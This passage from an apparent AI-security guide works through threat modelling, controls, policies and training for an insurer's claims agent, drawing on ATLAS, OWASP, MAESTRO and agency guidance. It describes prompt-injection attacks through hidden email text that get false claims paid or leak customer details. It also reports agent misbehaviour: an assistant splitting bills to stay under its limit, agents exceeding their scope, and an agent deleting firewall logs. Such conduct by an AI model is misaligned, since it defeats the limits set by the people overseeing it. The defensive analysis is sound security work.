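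ATLAS is most useful for tracing how an attack unfolds. In February 2026 the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which MITRE runs, applied it to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous human oversight. Its *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation* (2026) maps attacks on OpenClaw to ATLAS techniques and shows the order in which they happened, to find "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. The insurer can do the same on a whiteboard. Every attack on its money has to pass through the payment system, and every attack on its customers' data through the record lookup, so firm controls belong in those two places. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), by the consultancy Thoughtworks, makes a more modest case for the framework, arguing that teams without a shared vocabulary overlook security risks or reduce the discussion to ticking boxes.

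OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes ranked lists, which are quicker to use. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP, gives the ten entries of the August 2026 list for language-model applications in order:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency (more functions, permissions or autonomy than the job needs)
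4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption (uncontrolled use that runs up costs or stops the service)
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure (leaks of standing instructions and similar text)
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses (faults in the search that finds documents for the model)
10. Improper output handling

Earlier editions were based on practitioners' votes. ReversingLabs, a security vendor, reports that for 2026 the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and that 6,639 of them had enough detail for the project's software to sort. Prompt injection, the top entry, would not have made the list on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

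OWASP's explanation is that companies fight prompt injection hard, so fewer clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but it would be hard to disprove. Public databases are also unlikely to include a 490-euro fraud that an insurer never noticed. Alternatively, practitioners may overrate the attack because researchers talk about it so much. Either way, prompt injection stays high on the insurer's own list. The case for ranking excessive agency highly is stronger. It rose from sixth place to third, and Michael Bargury of Zenity, a vendor that contributes to OWASP's work, calls it the risk on which experts and the record agree most clearly (OWASP, 2026).

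*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) names the entries in OWASP's separate list for agents: goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents. The article gives a named example for six of the ten, such as the "Replit meltdown" for rogue agents. It gives none for cascading failures or insecure communication between agents, but these matter little to a company with a single agent.

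MAESTRO, which Huang published through the Cloud Security Alliance, divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, infrastructure, evaluation and monitoring, security and compliance, and the "ecosystem" where agents meet users and other agents. The group takes the layers in turn, so it examines parts that a diagram of emails and payments leaves in the background. On the monitoring layer, for instance, Huang lists logs that leak sensitive information, and the insurer's logs hold whole conversations with customers. But the lists are long, and some threats don't apply. The ecosystem layer has 13, and several of them, such as false ratings in a marketplace of agents, are irrelevant to a claims mailbox. *MAESTRO v2* (2026), which the Alliance released for open peer review in June, expands the seven layers to ten, so an organisation that starts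 now may have to redo some of its paperwork.

These aids overlap a good deal. The table shows one reasonable way to sort five of the insurer's threats.

| Threat | STRIDE | OWASP language-model list | OWASP agent list | MAESTRO layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text gets a false claim paid | Elevation of privilege | Prompt injection | Goal hijack | Ecosystem |
| A thief uses the assistant's login | Spoofing | No close match | Identity and privilege abuse | Ecosystem |
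| Someone alters the repair prices | Tampering | Data and model poisoning | Memory and context poisoning | Data operations |
| The assistant splits a bill by itself | None | Excessive agency | Rogue agents | Ecosystem, loosely |
| The supplier changes the model | None | Supply chain | Supply chain | Foundation models |

For a first exercise, the insurer could manage with STRIDE and the OWASP agent list, and turn to ATLAS when it plans its tests. Bishop Fox expects most teams to end up using STRIDE and MAESTRO together. None of these aids estimates how often a motor insurer will be attacked or what an attack will cost. They also don't cover ordinary fraud that works without tricking the model, such as a garage charging for a bumper it never replaced, so the claims handler has to raise those cases.

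### Ranking the threats to the claims assistant

The simplest way to rank threats is to multiply how often the group expects each one to happen in a year by what it would cost each time.

| Rank | Threat | Times a year | Cost each time | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hidden text makes the assistant send one customer's details to another | 4 | 15,000 euros | 60,000 euros |
| 2 | Hidden text gets a false claim paid | 120 | 450 euros | 54,000 euros |
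| 3 | A thief steals the assistant's login and copies the policy records | 0.02 (once in 50 years) | 2,000,000 euros | 40,000 euros |
| 4 | The supplier changes the model, and the assistant misjudges claims until someone notices | 0.5 | 30,000 euros | 15,000 euros |
| 5 | The assistant splits large bills to stay under its limit | 40 | 300 euros | 12,000 euros |
| 6 | The assistant wrongly tells a customer that the policy covers the damage | 20 | 500 euros | 10,000 euros |
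| 7 | Someone alters the repair prices or the assistant's notes | 0.1 | 80,000 euros | 8,000 euros |
| 8 | A flood of emails stops the service or runs up the supplier's bill | 1 | 5,000 euros | 5,000 euros |

A split bill costs the insurer little because most of the repair is genuine, so the insurer loses only the part a handler would have refused.

Nobody at the insurer can tell whether a login theft is likely once in 50 years or once in 25, but at the higher rate the stolen login has an expected loss of 80,000 euros and moves to the top of the table. The order of the top three threats therefore means little, though the gap between them and the other five is probably real. The table also leaves out how much harm a single event could do. The insurer could absorb 120 false claims without much trouble, but a two-million-euro loss might also drive customers away for years.

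Groups can also rank threats as they go, setting aside minor ones early, or list them all first and rank them at the end. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared the two approaches in an industrial case study. People who ranked early found twice as many high-priority threats and worked out detailed attacks, while those who ranked at the end found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished sooner. A group with one afternoon should therefore ask how much harm a threat could do as soon as somebody suggests it.

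The insurer can use the threat table to estimate how much a control would save. For the false claims, which rank second, suppose that 120 hidden-text emails succeed each year and that attackers ask for 90 per cent of the assistant's approval limit. The assistant makes 30,000 payments a year, 12,000 of them above 200 euros, and a claims handler costs 35 euros an hour.

| Control | Fraud losses a year | Extra staff time a year | Total |
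|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 5,000 euros | 540,000 euros | None | 540,000 euros |
| Limit of 500 euros, as now | 54,000 euros | None | 54,000 euros |
| Limit of 200 euros; handlers spend four minutes on each larger claim | 21,600 euros | 28,000 euros | 49,600 euros |
| Limit of 500 euros; a handler spends two minutes approving every payment and catches 70 per cent of false claims | 16,200 euros | 35,000 euros | 51,200 euros |

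Cutting the limit from 5,000 euros to 500 removes nine-tenths of the loss without taking any staff time. After that, a tighter limit or an approval step saves barely more than it costs. Approval also works less well when handlers are tired. If they caught only 30 per cent of false claims, the total would rise to 72,800 euros, which is worse than leaving things as they are. Microsoft's testers found that they could wear approvers down quite reliably.

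The answer changes if more people learn of the attack. With 1,200 successful emails a year instead of 120, the present limit would cost 540,000 euros, the 200-euro limit 244,000 euros and the approval step 197,000 euros. The insurer might keep the approval step ready but switched off until the number of suspicious claims passes an agreed level.

Neither control protects the other customer's details, the threat ranked first, because no payment is involved. This gap is easy to miss with agents because a payment limit is the obvious control.

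### Fixes, owners and tests

For each threat, the group can reduce the danger, remove the feature that causes it, pass the cost to an insurer or supplier, or accept it. The group might accept the threat of emails flooding the service, with the CISO's written sign-off. Every other threat needs a fix, a named owner, a date and a test.

| Threat | Fix | Owner | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another customer's details in a reply | The software opens only the policy registered to the sender's address and replies only to that address, whatever the model requests | Lead developer for claims | Request 50 other people's policies; every request must fail |
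| False claim paid | The payment system, not the prompt, enforces the 500-euro limit | Payments manager | Try to pay 501 euros |
| Stolen login | The key expires after an hour and works only from the assistant's own server | Identity engineer | Use a copied key from a laptop |
| Split bills | A rule adds up all the payments on one claim | Analyst in the security operations centre | Make two payments of 300 euros on one claim; the system must stop the second |
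| Model changes | Nightly test emails | Developer acting as security champion | Switch to another model and see whether the alarm goes off |

Threat-modelling exercises often produce vague fixes. In New York, two senior leaders of the agency reviewed the participants' 25 defence plans and found 9 too thin to carry out. One three-item plan listed better change control and better "roll back procedures" without explaining how to achieve either. The agency followed up well, however. Within a week of their sessions, six participants had turned a wall of the main meeting room into a board of urgent priorities, which staff worked through in two-week periods.

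A few attempts are enough to show whether the payment system accepts 501 euros, and the result holds until someone changes the code. Tests of how often a hidden instruction fools the model are less conclusive. If none of 300 varied emails succeeds, the success rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent. At 12,000 hostile emails a year, that could mean up to 120 successes, the figure in the insurer's table. The insurer should therefore prefer fixes that it can test as conclusively as the payment system.

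Staff don't have to write all the attacks themselves. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) describes scripted attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, and plans to release them publicly. Testers can choose which model the scripts attack, which would help them compare an old version with a new one.

### When to repeat the exercise

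Before the study, New York's staff typically assessed risk only during audits and when they approved a new system. That habit is more dangerous with agents because they gain new abilities so easily. Leath and Huang (2026) complain in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* that developers are putting agents into live use without any threat model.

Four events should lead the group to repeat the exercise. Each time, it can usually review only the part of the diagram that has changed.

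| Event | Example at the insurer | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier replaces the model behind the assistant | All the tests that measure a rate |
| New tool or permission | The assistant may now change a customer's bank details | The diagram, the STRIDE types for the new flow, and the ranking |
| New data source | The assistant starts to read garages' PDF invoices | Prompt injection and poisoning through that source |
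| Incident or near-miss | An analyst finds four payments on one claim | Whatever the group had assumed, and the likelihoods in the table |

The bank-details example shows why a small change deserves a session, even if someone would probably describe it as a minor convenience for customers. An attacker who could change the account on a file could go beyond small false claims and redirect a genuine payout of several thousand euros that a human had approved.

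Repeating the exercise on a schedule as well catches whatever these events miss. At least once a year is reasonable for an AI system that only answers questions. For an agent that can spend money or read customers' records, every six months is safer. These intervals are a judgement, not a research finding, but the catalogues of attack techniques do change quickly. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, by the security vendor Vectra AI, counts 84 techniques in the November 2025 release of ATLAS, 18 more than in September's. Many of the new entries concerned agents.

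A change in the model version is the hardest to notice. The insurer reaches the model over the internet, and the supplier can retrain it, adjust its filters or change how it handles long emails without changing its name. The insurer's own code stays the same, so nobody files a change request or calls a meeting. But the results from the 300 test emails apply only to the old model. The assistant could have become more cautious or easier to fool, and its standing instructions, which staff tuned to the old model's behaviour, could work less well.

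If the supplier offers a fixed, dated version of the model, the insurer should use it and schedule a repeat of the exercise for the date the supplier withdraws it. The insurer can also ask for a contract term requiring notice of changes to the model. Otherwise it has to monitor the model's behaviour. For example, it could send the same 200 hostile emails to a test copy of the assistant every night. If about 1 per cent normally succeed, an average of two a night, an alarm set at six would go off by chance about once in two months. If the true rate rose to 3 per cent, the alarm would go off on somewhat more than half of all nights, so staff would probably know within two or three days.

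These tests only cover the attacks in the test set, so they will miss a change that makes the assistant vulnerable to some new wording. Changes to the assistant don't affect the limit in the payment system, which is another reason to rely on it.

### How well does threat modelling work?

The best field evidence comes from a study that Stevens and colleagues ran with Cyber Command in New York. None of the 25 participants, who made up 37 per cent of the workforce, had applied a threat-modelling method before. After a one-hour class, each had a one-hour individual session on their own work, using a method called Center of Gravity. In this method, participants start from the one asset on which everything else depends, then identify what it needs, what could break it and who could exploit that. Applying the method took 37 minutes on average.

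The participants came up with 147 ways to reduce risk. By their own account, a third of these were new and nearly another third improved on existing measures. After 30 days, 20 of the 25 used ideas from the training in their daily work. Over the first 120 days the agency recorded these results:

- Stricter login checks, which it had introduced for 80 accounts, stopped attackers from taking over five privileged ones.
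- Monitoring software on 1,331 previously unwatched machines picked up 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of them critical.
- A 24-hour trial in which 17 outside researchers hunted for flaws found three in a public web server.

That is a lot for about 50 hours of staff time, not counting the later cost of the fixes. But the study had no control group, and its participants were volunteers. The fixes were standard ones, such as a second login step, and any competent auditor might have suggested them. Stevens and colleagues answer that the city already followed the official standards and still hadn't taken these steps. Their result is good evidence that the exercise gets neglected work done, but weaker evidence that it finds threats nobody would otherwise have thought of, which matters more for AI systems.

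Scandariato and colleagues measured how accurately and completely teams find threats with STRIDE, in a study of 57 master's students in computer science over three years. In the first two years, ten teams applied STRIDE to a system for publishing digital newspapers, and two experts compared each team's list with the threats that applied to the system. On average, a team found 21 real threats, reported 5 false ones and missed 39. Precision, the share of reported threats that were real, averaged 0.81. Recall, the share of real threats that the team found, averaged 0.36. In the third year, with four teams and a system that already had some security built in, precision averaged 0.76 and recall 0.31.

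The best team found 53 threats and missed 2, while the worst found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent longer didn't find more correct threats, but teams that rated the search as difficult tended to, so finding it easy may be a sign that a group has missed some. The students were novices, so working analysts may do better, and the experts counted misses against a standard catalogue in which many entries may be trivial. Still, the insurer would be unwise to treat one afternoon's list as complete.

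A second group working separately would help. If each group missed 64 per cent of the threats and their misses were unrelated, together they would miss 41 per cent. But two groups from the same company would overlook many of the same things, so the insurer might do better to give its outside testers the diagram but not the list.

Practitioners have little evidence for choosing a threat-modelling technique. Earlier experiments were inconclusive, so *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and colleagues, 2022) repeated an earlier comparison of working through a diagram element by element with working through it interaction by interaction.

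There is even less evidence that the threat-modelling aids made for AI work. OWASP's 2026 incident count is a large test of which risks belong on a list, but it doesn't show whether groups that use the list find more threats. The OpenClaw investigation was a case study of one agent. A useful trial, which nobody seems to have published, would give the same agent to several groups, some using STRIDE alone and some also using MAESTRO or the OWASP lists, and count the threats each group found and missed.

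The insurer could also ask a language model to draft the list of threats, and free playbooks already turn a coding assistant into a guide for the exercise. Novices using STRIDE missed about two-thirds of the threats and reported few false ones, so a tool that suggests many more candidates might help. Microsoft's early STRIDE tool, which did not use AI, generated a very long list of threats that users then had to cut down, and Scandariato and colleagues note that its replacement no longer generated the list. A language model could presumably write a more relevant list, but someone would still have to read it and decide which entries apply. The insurer's group should probably make its own list first and then compare it with the model's, because people who start from a fluent draft tend to stop looking for other threats.

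## Which security policies do AI systems need, and how are they enforced?

The threat-modelling exercise dealt with one agent that everybody at the insurer already knew about. Security policies have to cover every AI system the company uses, so the insurer needs an inventory of those systems before it writes the rules.

### What the inventory records

An AI inventory has one entry for each model, agent or AI tool. The claims assistant's entry might look like this.

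| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of claims, with the lead developer for claims as technical contact |
| Model and version | The supplier's dated version, and the date the supplier will withdraw it |
| Data | Claims mailbox, policy records, repair prices, the assistant's own notes |
| Tools | Look up a policy, send a reply, order a payment |
| Permissions | One policy per email, payments up to 500 euros, a key that expires after an hour |
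| Supplier | Contract, emergency contact, notice period for model changes |
| Reviews | Date of the last threat model and of the next one |

The owner should be a named person with the authority to switch the system off. If the entry lists only a department, the security team has to search for that person during an incident.

*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, recommends keeping a trusted inventory of agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't in it (CISA, 2026). Developers then have a reason to keep the inventory up to date, because an unlisted agent can't log in to anything.

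At the insurer, a weekly script could compare the inventory with the accounts that contacted a model supplier in the past seven days. Accounts missing from the inventory are unknown agents, and inventory entries with no traffic probably belong to agents that someone forgot to retire.

### Finding the tools nobody listed

The registry does not stop a claims handler from pasting a customer's medical report into a personal chatbot account, because that account needs no access to the insurer's systems. This is an example of shadow AI, the use of AI tools or agents that the organisation has not approved or does not know about. Sentra (2026), a data-security vendor drawing on Verizon's 2026 breach report, reports that 45 per cent of employees regularly use AI on company devices, up from 15 per cent a year earlier, and that 67 per cent of those users reach AI services through non-company accounts.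 At those rates, 900 of the insurer's 2,000 staff would use AI regularly, about 600 of them through personal accounts.

ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), an article in a trade publication on data and legal technology, argues that companies should look for shadow AI before they write rules about it. It suggests four places to look, each of which misses some of it.

| Where to look | What it reveals | What it misses |
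|---|---|---|
| Network logs | Work devices that connect to AI services | AI features inside software the company already uses |
| Browser records on work devices | The AI sites that staff open | Private phones |
| Single sign-on logs (records of the one work login that opens many services) | Tools that staff joined with their work login | Personal accounts |
| Expense claims | Subscriptions that staff paid for | Free tools |

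These methods find people using chatbots more easily than they find agents. *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals. Token Security, which sells security for agent identities, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Unknown agents turned up most often in internal scripts and automation (51 per cent) and on language-model platforms (47 per cent), followed by developer-created workflows and purchased online software with built-in automation (40 per cent each). To find those agents, the insurer would have to search its own code for model suppliers' addresses and keys, and check the settings of its office software for AI functions that a supplier has switched on.

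Employers also can't monitor everything. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* reports that 46 per cent of security chiefs surveyed by the security vendor Trellix named privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring as a barrier to detecting insider incidents, the most common answer. The insurer could record which AI sites a work device visits without recording what the employee typed, and tell staff about this.

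### Seven policies

The clauses below are drafts for the insurer. Each needs to be enforced in software, because people will otherwise forget to follow it on a busy day.

**Staff use of outside AI tools**

> Staff may use the AI tools on the approved list, through their work account. They must not put customer records, health details or passwords into any other AI tool. The security team answers requests for new tools within five working days.

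The insurer can block uploads to unapproved AI sites and run data-loss prevention software, which looks for things such as policy numbers in outgoing text. Blocking usually fails when an employee uses a personal account at an approved supplier, because the web address is the same. Some suppliers let a company restrict access from its network to its own accounts, and the insurer should ask for this feature before signing a contract. None of these controls stops a handler from photographing the screen with a private phone.

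**Approval of third-party models**

> Nobody may run an outside model unless it comes from the company's own model store. The security lead adds a model after checking its publisher, file format and test results, and records the exact version.

Work machines should have no access to public model libraries. When the security lead approves a model, the model store records its checksum, a short code calculated from the file. The software that loads models then refuses any file whose code doesn't match. These controls would have stopped the analyst who downloaded the car-photograph model with the misspelt name. They would not catch a backdoor in a model that had passed the approval checks.

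The rule often covers too little. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), an account of IBM's latest annual breach study, describes similar rates of security incidents for open-source and vendor models, yet companies tend to worry about free downloads and trust paid suppliers. The rule should also cover plugins and other tools. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can publish malicious tools or agents under familiar-looking names, known as "squatting", and that agents can load new software packages while they run. They recommend a fixed list of approved tools and versions.

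**Agent identities and permissions**

> Each agent has its own account, which no person or other agent may use. The system refuses any action that the inventory does not list. No agent may change its own permissions.

The payment system and the policy database should check the assistant's permission on every request. If they check only when the assistant starts up, an attacker can exploit a permission that the insurer has since withdrawn.

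This policy mostly fails because permissions that are no longer needed build up over time. For example, the assistant gets access to garages' invoices for a week's trial, and nobody removes the access when the trial ends. Many companies also let an agent go beyond its permissions. When an agent exceeds its scope, 38 per cent of the Cloud Security Alliance's respondents require a human to approve the action, 24 per cent require a log entry, and only 11 per cent block it automatically. *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), by the US law firm Baker Donelson, reports that 46 per cent of the organisations in IBM's study secure the non-human identities in their AI work. Of those, 55 per cent manage these identities from creation to removal and 36 per cent monitor their behaviour, which is about 25 and 17 per cent of the whole sample.

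**Access to weights and prompts**

Only named staff may read or change an agent's standing instructions, and nobody may release their own change. Nobody has permanent access to the weights of a model the company trains. Permission to read them expires after a day.

The insurer can keep its prompts in the same version-control system as its code, which already records who changed what and can require a second person's approval. The claims assistant then loads its instructions from a store it can read but not alter. Prompts can still leak when a developer pastes one into a support ticket or leaves an old version on a test server, so the insurer should assume that they will and keep passwords and fraud thresholds out of them. It has model weights to protect only if it trains a model on its claims. In that case, one encrypted store and an alarm on large transfers would be a reasonable start, though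 frontier developers need far more.

**Logging and retention**

The software records every email an agent reads, every request it makes, the model version and the action that follows. No agent may write to or delete from the log store. The company keeps logs for 13 months and then deletes them.

The program around the model should write the log, because an agent's own account of what it did may be wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend running agents without write access to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a human reviews it.

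Companies often choose the retention period to save on storage, but this is a false economy for a text-based agent. If the claims assistant handles 60,000 emails a year and each adds 100 kilobytes to the log, a year's log is only 6 gigabytes. Photographs would add more, but the claims system already stores them. According to ComplexDiscovery, organisations in IBM's study took an average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach. A company that deletes its logs after 90 days would have no logs left from the first five months of such a breach.

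One reason to delete logs eventually is that logs of customers' conversations are worth stealing. Another is that they may count as business records that a court can demand. Lawyers can't preserve those records if nobody knew the tool was in use.

**Change approval**

> An agent's owner and the security lead must first approve any change to its model, prompt, tools, data sources or permissions. A new ability runs on a test copy, then on one claim in twenty.

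The release software can enforce a change-approval policy by refusing any version that doesn't match an approved request. It can also keep the previous version ready so that staff can return to it within minutes. The policy fails when people don't recognise something as a change, such as when a manager ticks a box in a supplier's settings page that lets the assistant read the shared calendar.

It also fails when the wrong people approve. IRONSCALES, an email-security vendor, commissioned a survey of 501 US IT and security professionals at organisations with 1,000 to 10,000 employees. IT was the main approver of agents, plugins and connectors at 78 per cent of the organisations, and security at 6 per cent. Among those that had suffered an agent-related incident, 39 per cent reported that an employee had given an AI tool access that security would not have approved. IT departments can review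 access well, but people usually judge them on how quickly they get things working.

**Retirement of agents**

Every agent's account expires after six months unless its owner renews it. The identity system disables expired accounts, and thirty days later the identity engineer deletes their keys and archives their logs.

Expiry by default helps most when an agent's owner has left the company, since nobody has to remember that the agent exists. Disabling the account before deleting anything gives people a month to report that something else depended on it. Without such a rule, the agent keeps its mailbox and its keys because no one wants to break an unknown process. The Cloud Security Alliance calls the result "retirement debt", and only 21 per cent of its respondents had a formal process for decommissioning agents.

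### The joint guidance on agents

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the dangers of agents into five kinds, each with an invented scenario.

- **Privilege risks.** A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's rights to alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal.
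- **Design and configuration risks.** An agent that sorts support tickets includes an outside scheduling component with too much access. The agent keeps relying on old permission decisions, so an attacker who controls the component can reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.
- **Behaviour risks.** An insider asks a software-patching agent to install an update and, while it is at it, to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has the permissions, so it deletes the evidence.
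- **Structural risks.** Several agents hand vague tasks back and forth until the system slows down, accept each other's invented results as true, and then pick up a malicious tool.
- **Accountability risks.** A chain of agents approves a wrong payment, and the logs are too scattered for anyone to establish which agent caused it.

The seven policies deal reasonably well with privilege, design and accountability risks. Behaviour risks are harder to control, because an agent can do harm without breaking any permission, as happened with the split repair bill. Structural risks barely arise with a single agent. If the insurer adds a second agent to order spare parts, the new agent should treat anything the claims assistant passes to it as untrusted, like a customer's email.

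The agencies' main advice is that, until security practices and standards mature, organisations should assume that AI agents may behave unexpectedly and prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

The insurer can apply this to its payments. Suppose an attacker finds a wording that works every time and sends 400 emails overnight, each asking for 490 euros. If the assistant pays at once, the insurer will have lost 196,000 euros by morning, more than three times the 54,000 it expects to lose to such fraud in a year. If the payment system instead holds each order until the following afternoon, staff will see 400 payments instead of the usual 82 or so a day, and can cancel them. The hold makes honest customers wait a day longer for their money.

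A daily ceiling of 150 payments is a form of containment that would cap the overnight loss at 73,500 euros even without the hold. After a hailstorm, honest claims would reach the ceiling too, and handlers would have to take over. Neither the ceiling nor the hold helps with a reply that contains another customer's address, because nobody can recall a sent email.

Taken literally, the guidance would rule out the claims assistant, because the agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and the assistant reads personal records and spends money. The agencies also suggest considering simpler ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping tasks that have little value. The insurer could follow the advice strictly by limiting the assistant to sorting emails and drafting decisions for handlers to approve. This is the approval step from the threat model, and it would cost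 the same 35,000 euros a year in staff time and carry the same risk of tired approvers.

The insurer could also argue that limits enforced outside the model make the task low-risk. This is convincing for payments, because the 500-euro limit and the hold cap how much it could lose in one night. It is weaker for customer records, because one mistake in the lookup software could expose every customer's data. The insurer should first narrow the access to records and have the CISO sign any departure from the guidance.

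The guidance contains more than a hundred recommended practices, unranked and with no measurements of how well they work. A team of twelve has to choose among them, and the registry, narrow permissions, separate logs and a way to undo actions seem the best places to start. NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA have also published ten practices for control incidents, which matter most for the incident response plan.

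### How far practice lags behind

Few organisations have these basics in place. Of the Cloud Security Alliance's respondents, 82 per cent had discovered an unknown agent in the past year, and 41 per cent had done so more than once. Yet 68 per cent were highly confident that they could see the agents in their organisation, so at least half of all respondents had that confidence and had also discovered an unknown agent.

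These two results may be compatible, although the Alliance treats them as a contradiction. A company that searches properly will find agents it didn't know about and may then reasonably feel confident, whereas a company that never searches will find none. The 82 per cent figure shows that unlisted agents are common, but it doesn't support the claim in the survey's press release that 82 per cent of companies have unknown agents now.

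For Trellix's study, *Mind of the CISO: The New Insider*, an independent agency surveyed 600 CISOs and other senior security leaders at companies with more than 1,000 employees in August and September 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة جديدة* (2026). Among them, 63 per cent lacked sufficient visibility into how employees use AI tools, and 68 per cent said their policies did not address AI risks very well.

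In the study, 95 per cent of the companies had an insider incident linked to an AI agent or other autonomous system, though Help Net Security points out that this counts any linked incident, however small. Careless or deliberate acts by people still made up 72 per cent of insider incidents on average. The survey's national results need particular caution. Khaleej Times' *UAE firms lose $2.88m a year to insider security incidents* (2026) reports that three-quarters of respondents in the United Arab Emirates lacked visibility, but only 40 people there took part, so the difference from the overall figure could easily be chance.

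IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* is the longest-running of the three studies. IBM (2026) sponsored and analysed the latest edition, for which the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. Only 32 per cent had a finished AI governance policy, down from 37 per cent a year earlier, according to ComplexDiscovery. Another 33 per cent were still writing one. The share with strict approval processes for AI fell from 45 to 38 per cent, and the share that regularly audited for unsanctioned AI fell from 34 to 29 per cent. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that only 19 per cent coordinated their governance and security teams.

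Over the same period, security incidents involving shadow AI rose from 20 to 43 per cent of the sample, and breaches involving it cost an average of 5.39 million dollars, against 4.99 million for all breaches. The size of the rise is uncertain because the two figures are described differently. IBM (2025) described the earlier one as the share of organisations that reported a breach "due to" shadow AI, which is narrower than an incident involving it. Cybersecurity Dive (2026), a trade news site, describes the new one as a share of incidents, not of organisations. The two samples also contain different companies, so the figures don't show that any particular company got worse.

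### Why these figures don't show that policies prevent losses

IBM studied only organisations that had a breach. If good policies kept some organisations from being breached, those organisations are missing from the data, so the study can't measure how well policies prevent breaches. At most it can show whether breached organisations with a certain policy lost less money than those without it.

Its most persuasive result concerns access controls. An AI model or application was involved in a security incident at 21 per cent of the organisations, and 92 per cent of those lacked proper access controls on their AI. Across the whole sample, 40 per cent had access controls on AI models and data. If both figures measure the same kind of control, about 241 organisations had controls and 10 of them (4 per cent) had an AI incident, compared with 116 of the 361 without controls (32 per cent).

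Much of this eightfold difference may come from how people answered. An organisation that has just had an attacker in its AI system is unlikely to describe its access controls as proper. The two questions were probably also different, since ComplexDiscovery describes the 92 per cent as lacking role-based access and a second login step on the models themselves. Companies with good access controls also tend to be good at other things, such as fixing faults quickly. Limiting access is still sound advice because it is easy to see how it stops an attack, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

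IBM's savings estimates for individual measures have similar problems. Breaches cost about 226,000 dollars less than average at organisations with identity and access management, and about 201,000 dollars more than average at those with poor visibility of their applications. ComplexDiscovery stresses that the study looked at each factor separately, relied on organisations' own reports and used a sample too selective for margins of error. The findings also favour identity and encryption products, which IBM sells.

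IRONSCALES reports what it calls a "preparedness paradox": 93 per cent of organisations have an incident response plan that covers agents, yet at 77 per cent an agent or AI tool had acted on content that turned out to be malicious, misleading or unauthorised. This doesn't show that plans are useless, because a response plan limits the damage after an incident and doesn't stop an agent from reading a malicious email. The comparison group is also small, since only about 35 organisations didn't report having a plan. To show that policies prevent losses, researchers would have to record companies' controls first and count their incidents afterwards.

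### Do strict rules push staff towards unapproved tools?

The objection is that a handler who can summarise a 40-page medical report in two minutes with a chatbot will not go back to spending an hour on it because of a memo. If the company bans the chatbot, the handler will use it at home or on a private phone, where the company has no logs and no contract with the supplier, so the company will know less about how staff use the chatbot than it did before the ban.

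People who respond to this objection usually agree that a ban alone doesn't work. They recommend giving staff an approved tool about as good as the banned ones, deciding on requests quickly, and blocking only the riskiest uses. Defenders of strict rules can still point out that some data should not go to an outside supplier under any contract, and that a clear ban makes it easier to discipline someone who ignores it.

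Nobody seems to have directly tested the objection that strict approval drives staff to shadow AI. Sentra found that 67 per cent of AI users rely on non-company accounts, which fits the objection but fits equally well with companies that have no rule and never bought a tool. IBM's figures are mild evidence against it, because shadow AI incidents doubled as strict approval became rarer. But AI use also tripled over that time, according to Sentra, which could hide an effect in either direction.

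Cost probably explains some bans, because announcing a ban costs almost nothing, while an approved chatbot needs paid licences. If a licence costs 20 euros a month per user, covering the insurer's roughly 600 personal-account users would cost about 144,000 euros a year, nearly as much as its 172,000 euros of new spending on AI security.

The insurer could test this by buying licences for half of its claims offices, chosen at random, keeping the rules the same everywhere, and comparing the traffic from work devices to unapproved AI sites over three months. If that traffic fell sharply only in the offices with licences, the lack of a licensed tool was the problem and the insurer should buy licences for the rest. If it hardly changed, staff are using personal accounts for some other reason, such as habit or a wish to keep their employer from reading their questions. The traffic count would miss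 private phones, so the insurer should also survey staff anonymously.

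## What should employees be taught, and does the training work?

Licences, blocked uploads and narrow permissions protect the insurer even when employees forget the rules, but some risks still depend on what people decide. Employees need different training because they make different decisions. A claims handler chooses whether to type a customer's diagnosis into a chatbot, a developer chooses which records an agent can open, and a director chooses whether to switch the agent off.

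### What each group should be able to do

Each course should prepare people for a particular task, and the insurer can test whether they can do it.

| Group | What they should be able to do | A test |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | Keep customer data out of unapproved AI tools, and report odd behaviour by an agent | Sort ten sample texts into "may paste" and "may not paste" |
| Developers | Treat everything a model reads or writes as untrusted, and give an agent only the permissions it needs | Find the excessive permission in a sample agent |
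| Machine-learning staff | Show where each dataset and model came from, and keep weights in the approved store | Refuse a model file whose checksum doesn't match |
| Security responders | Work out from the logs what an agent read, requested and did | Find the email that caused a wrong payment |
| Executives | Decide when to shut a system down, and who may do it | Make the decision in ten minutes on incomplete facts |

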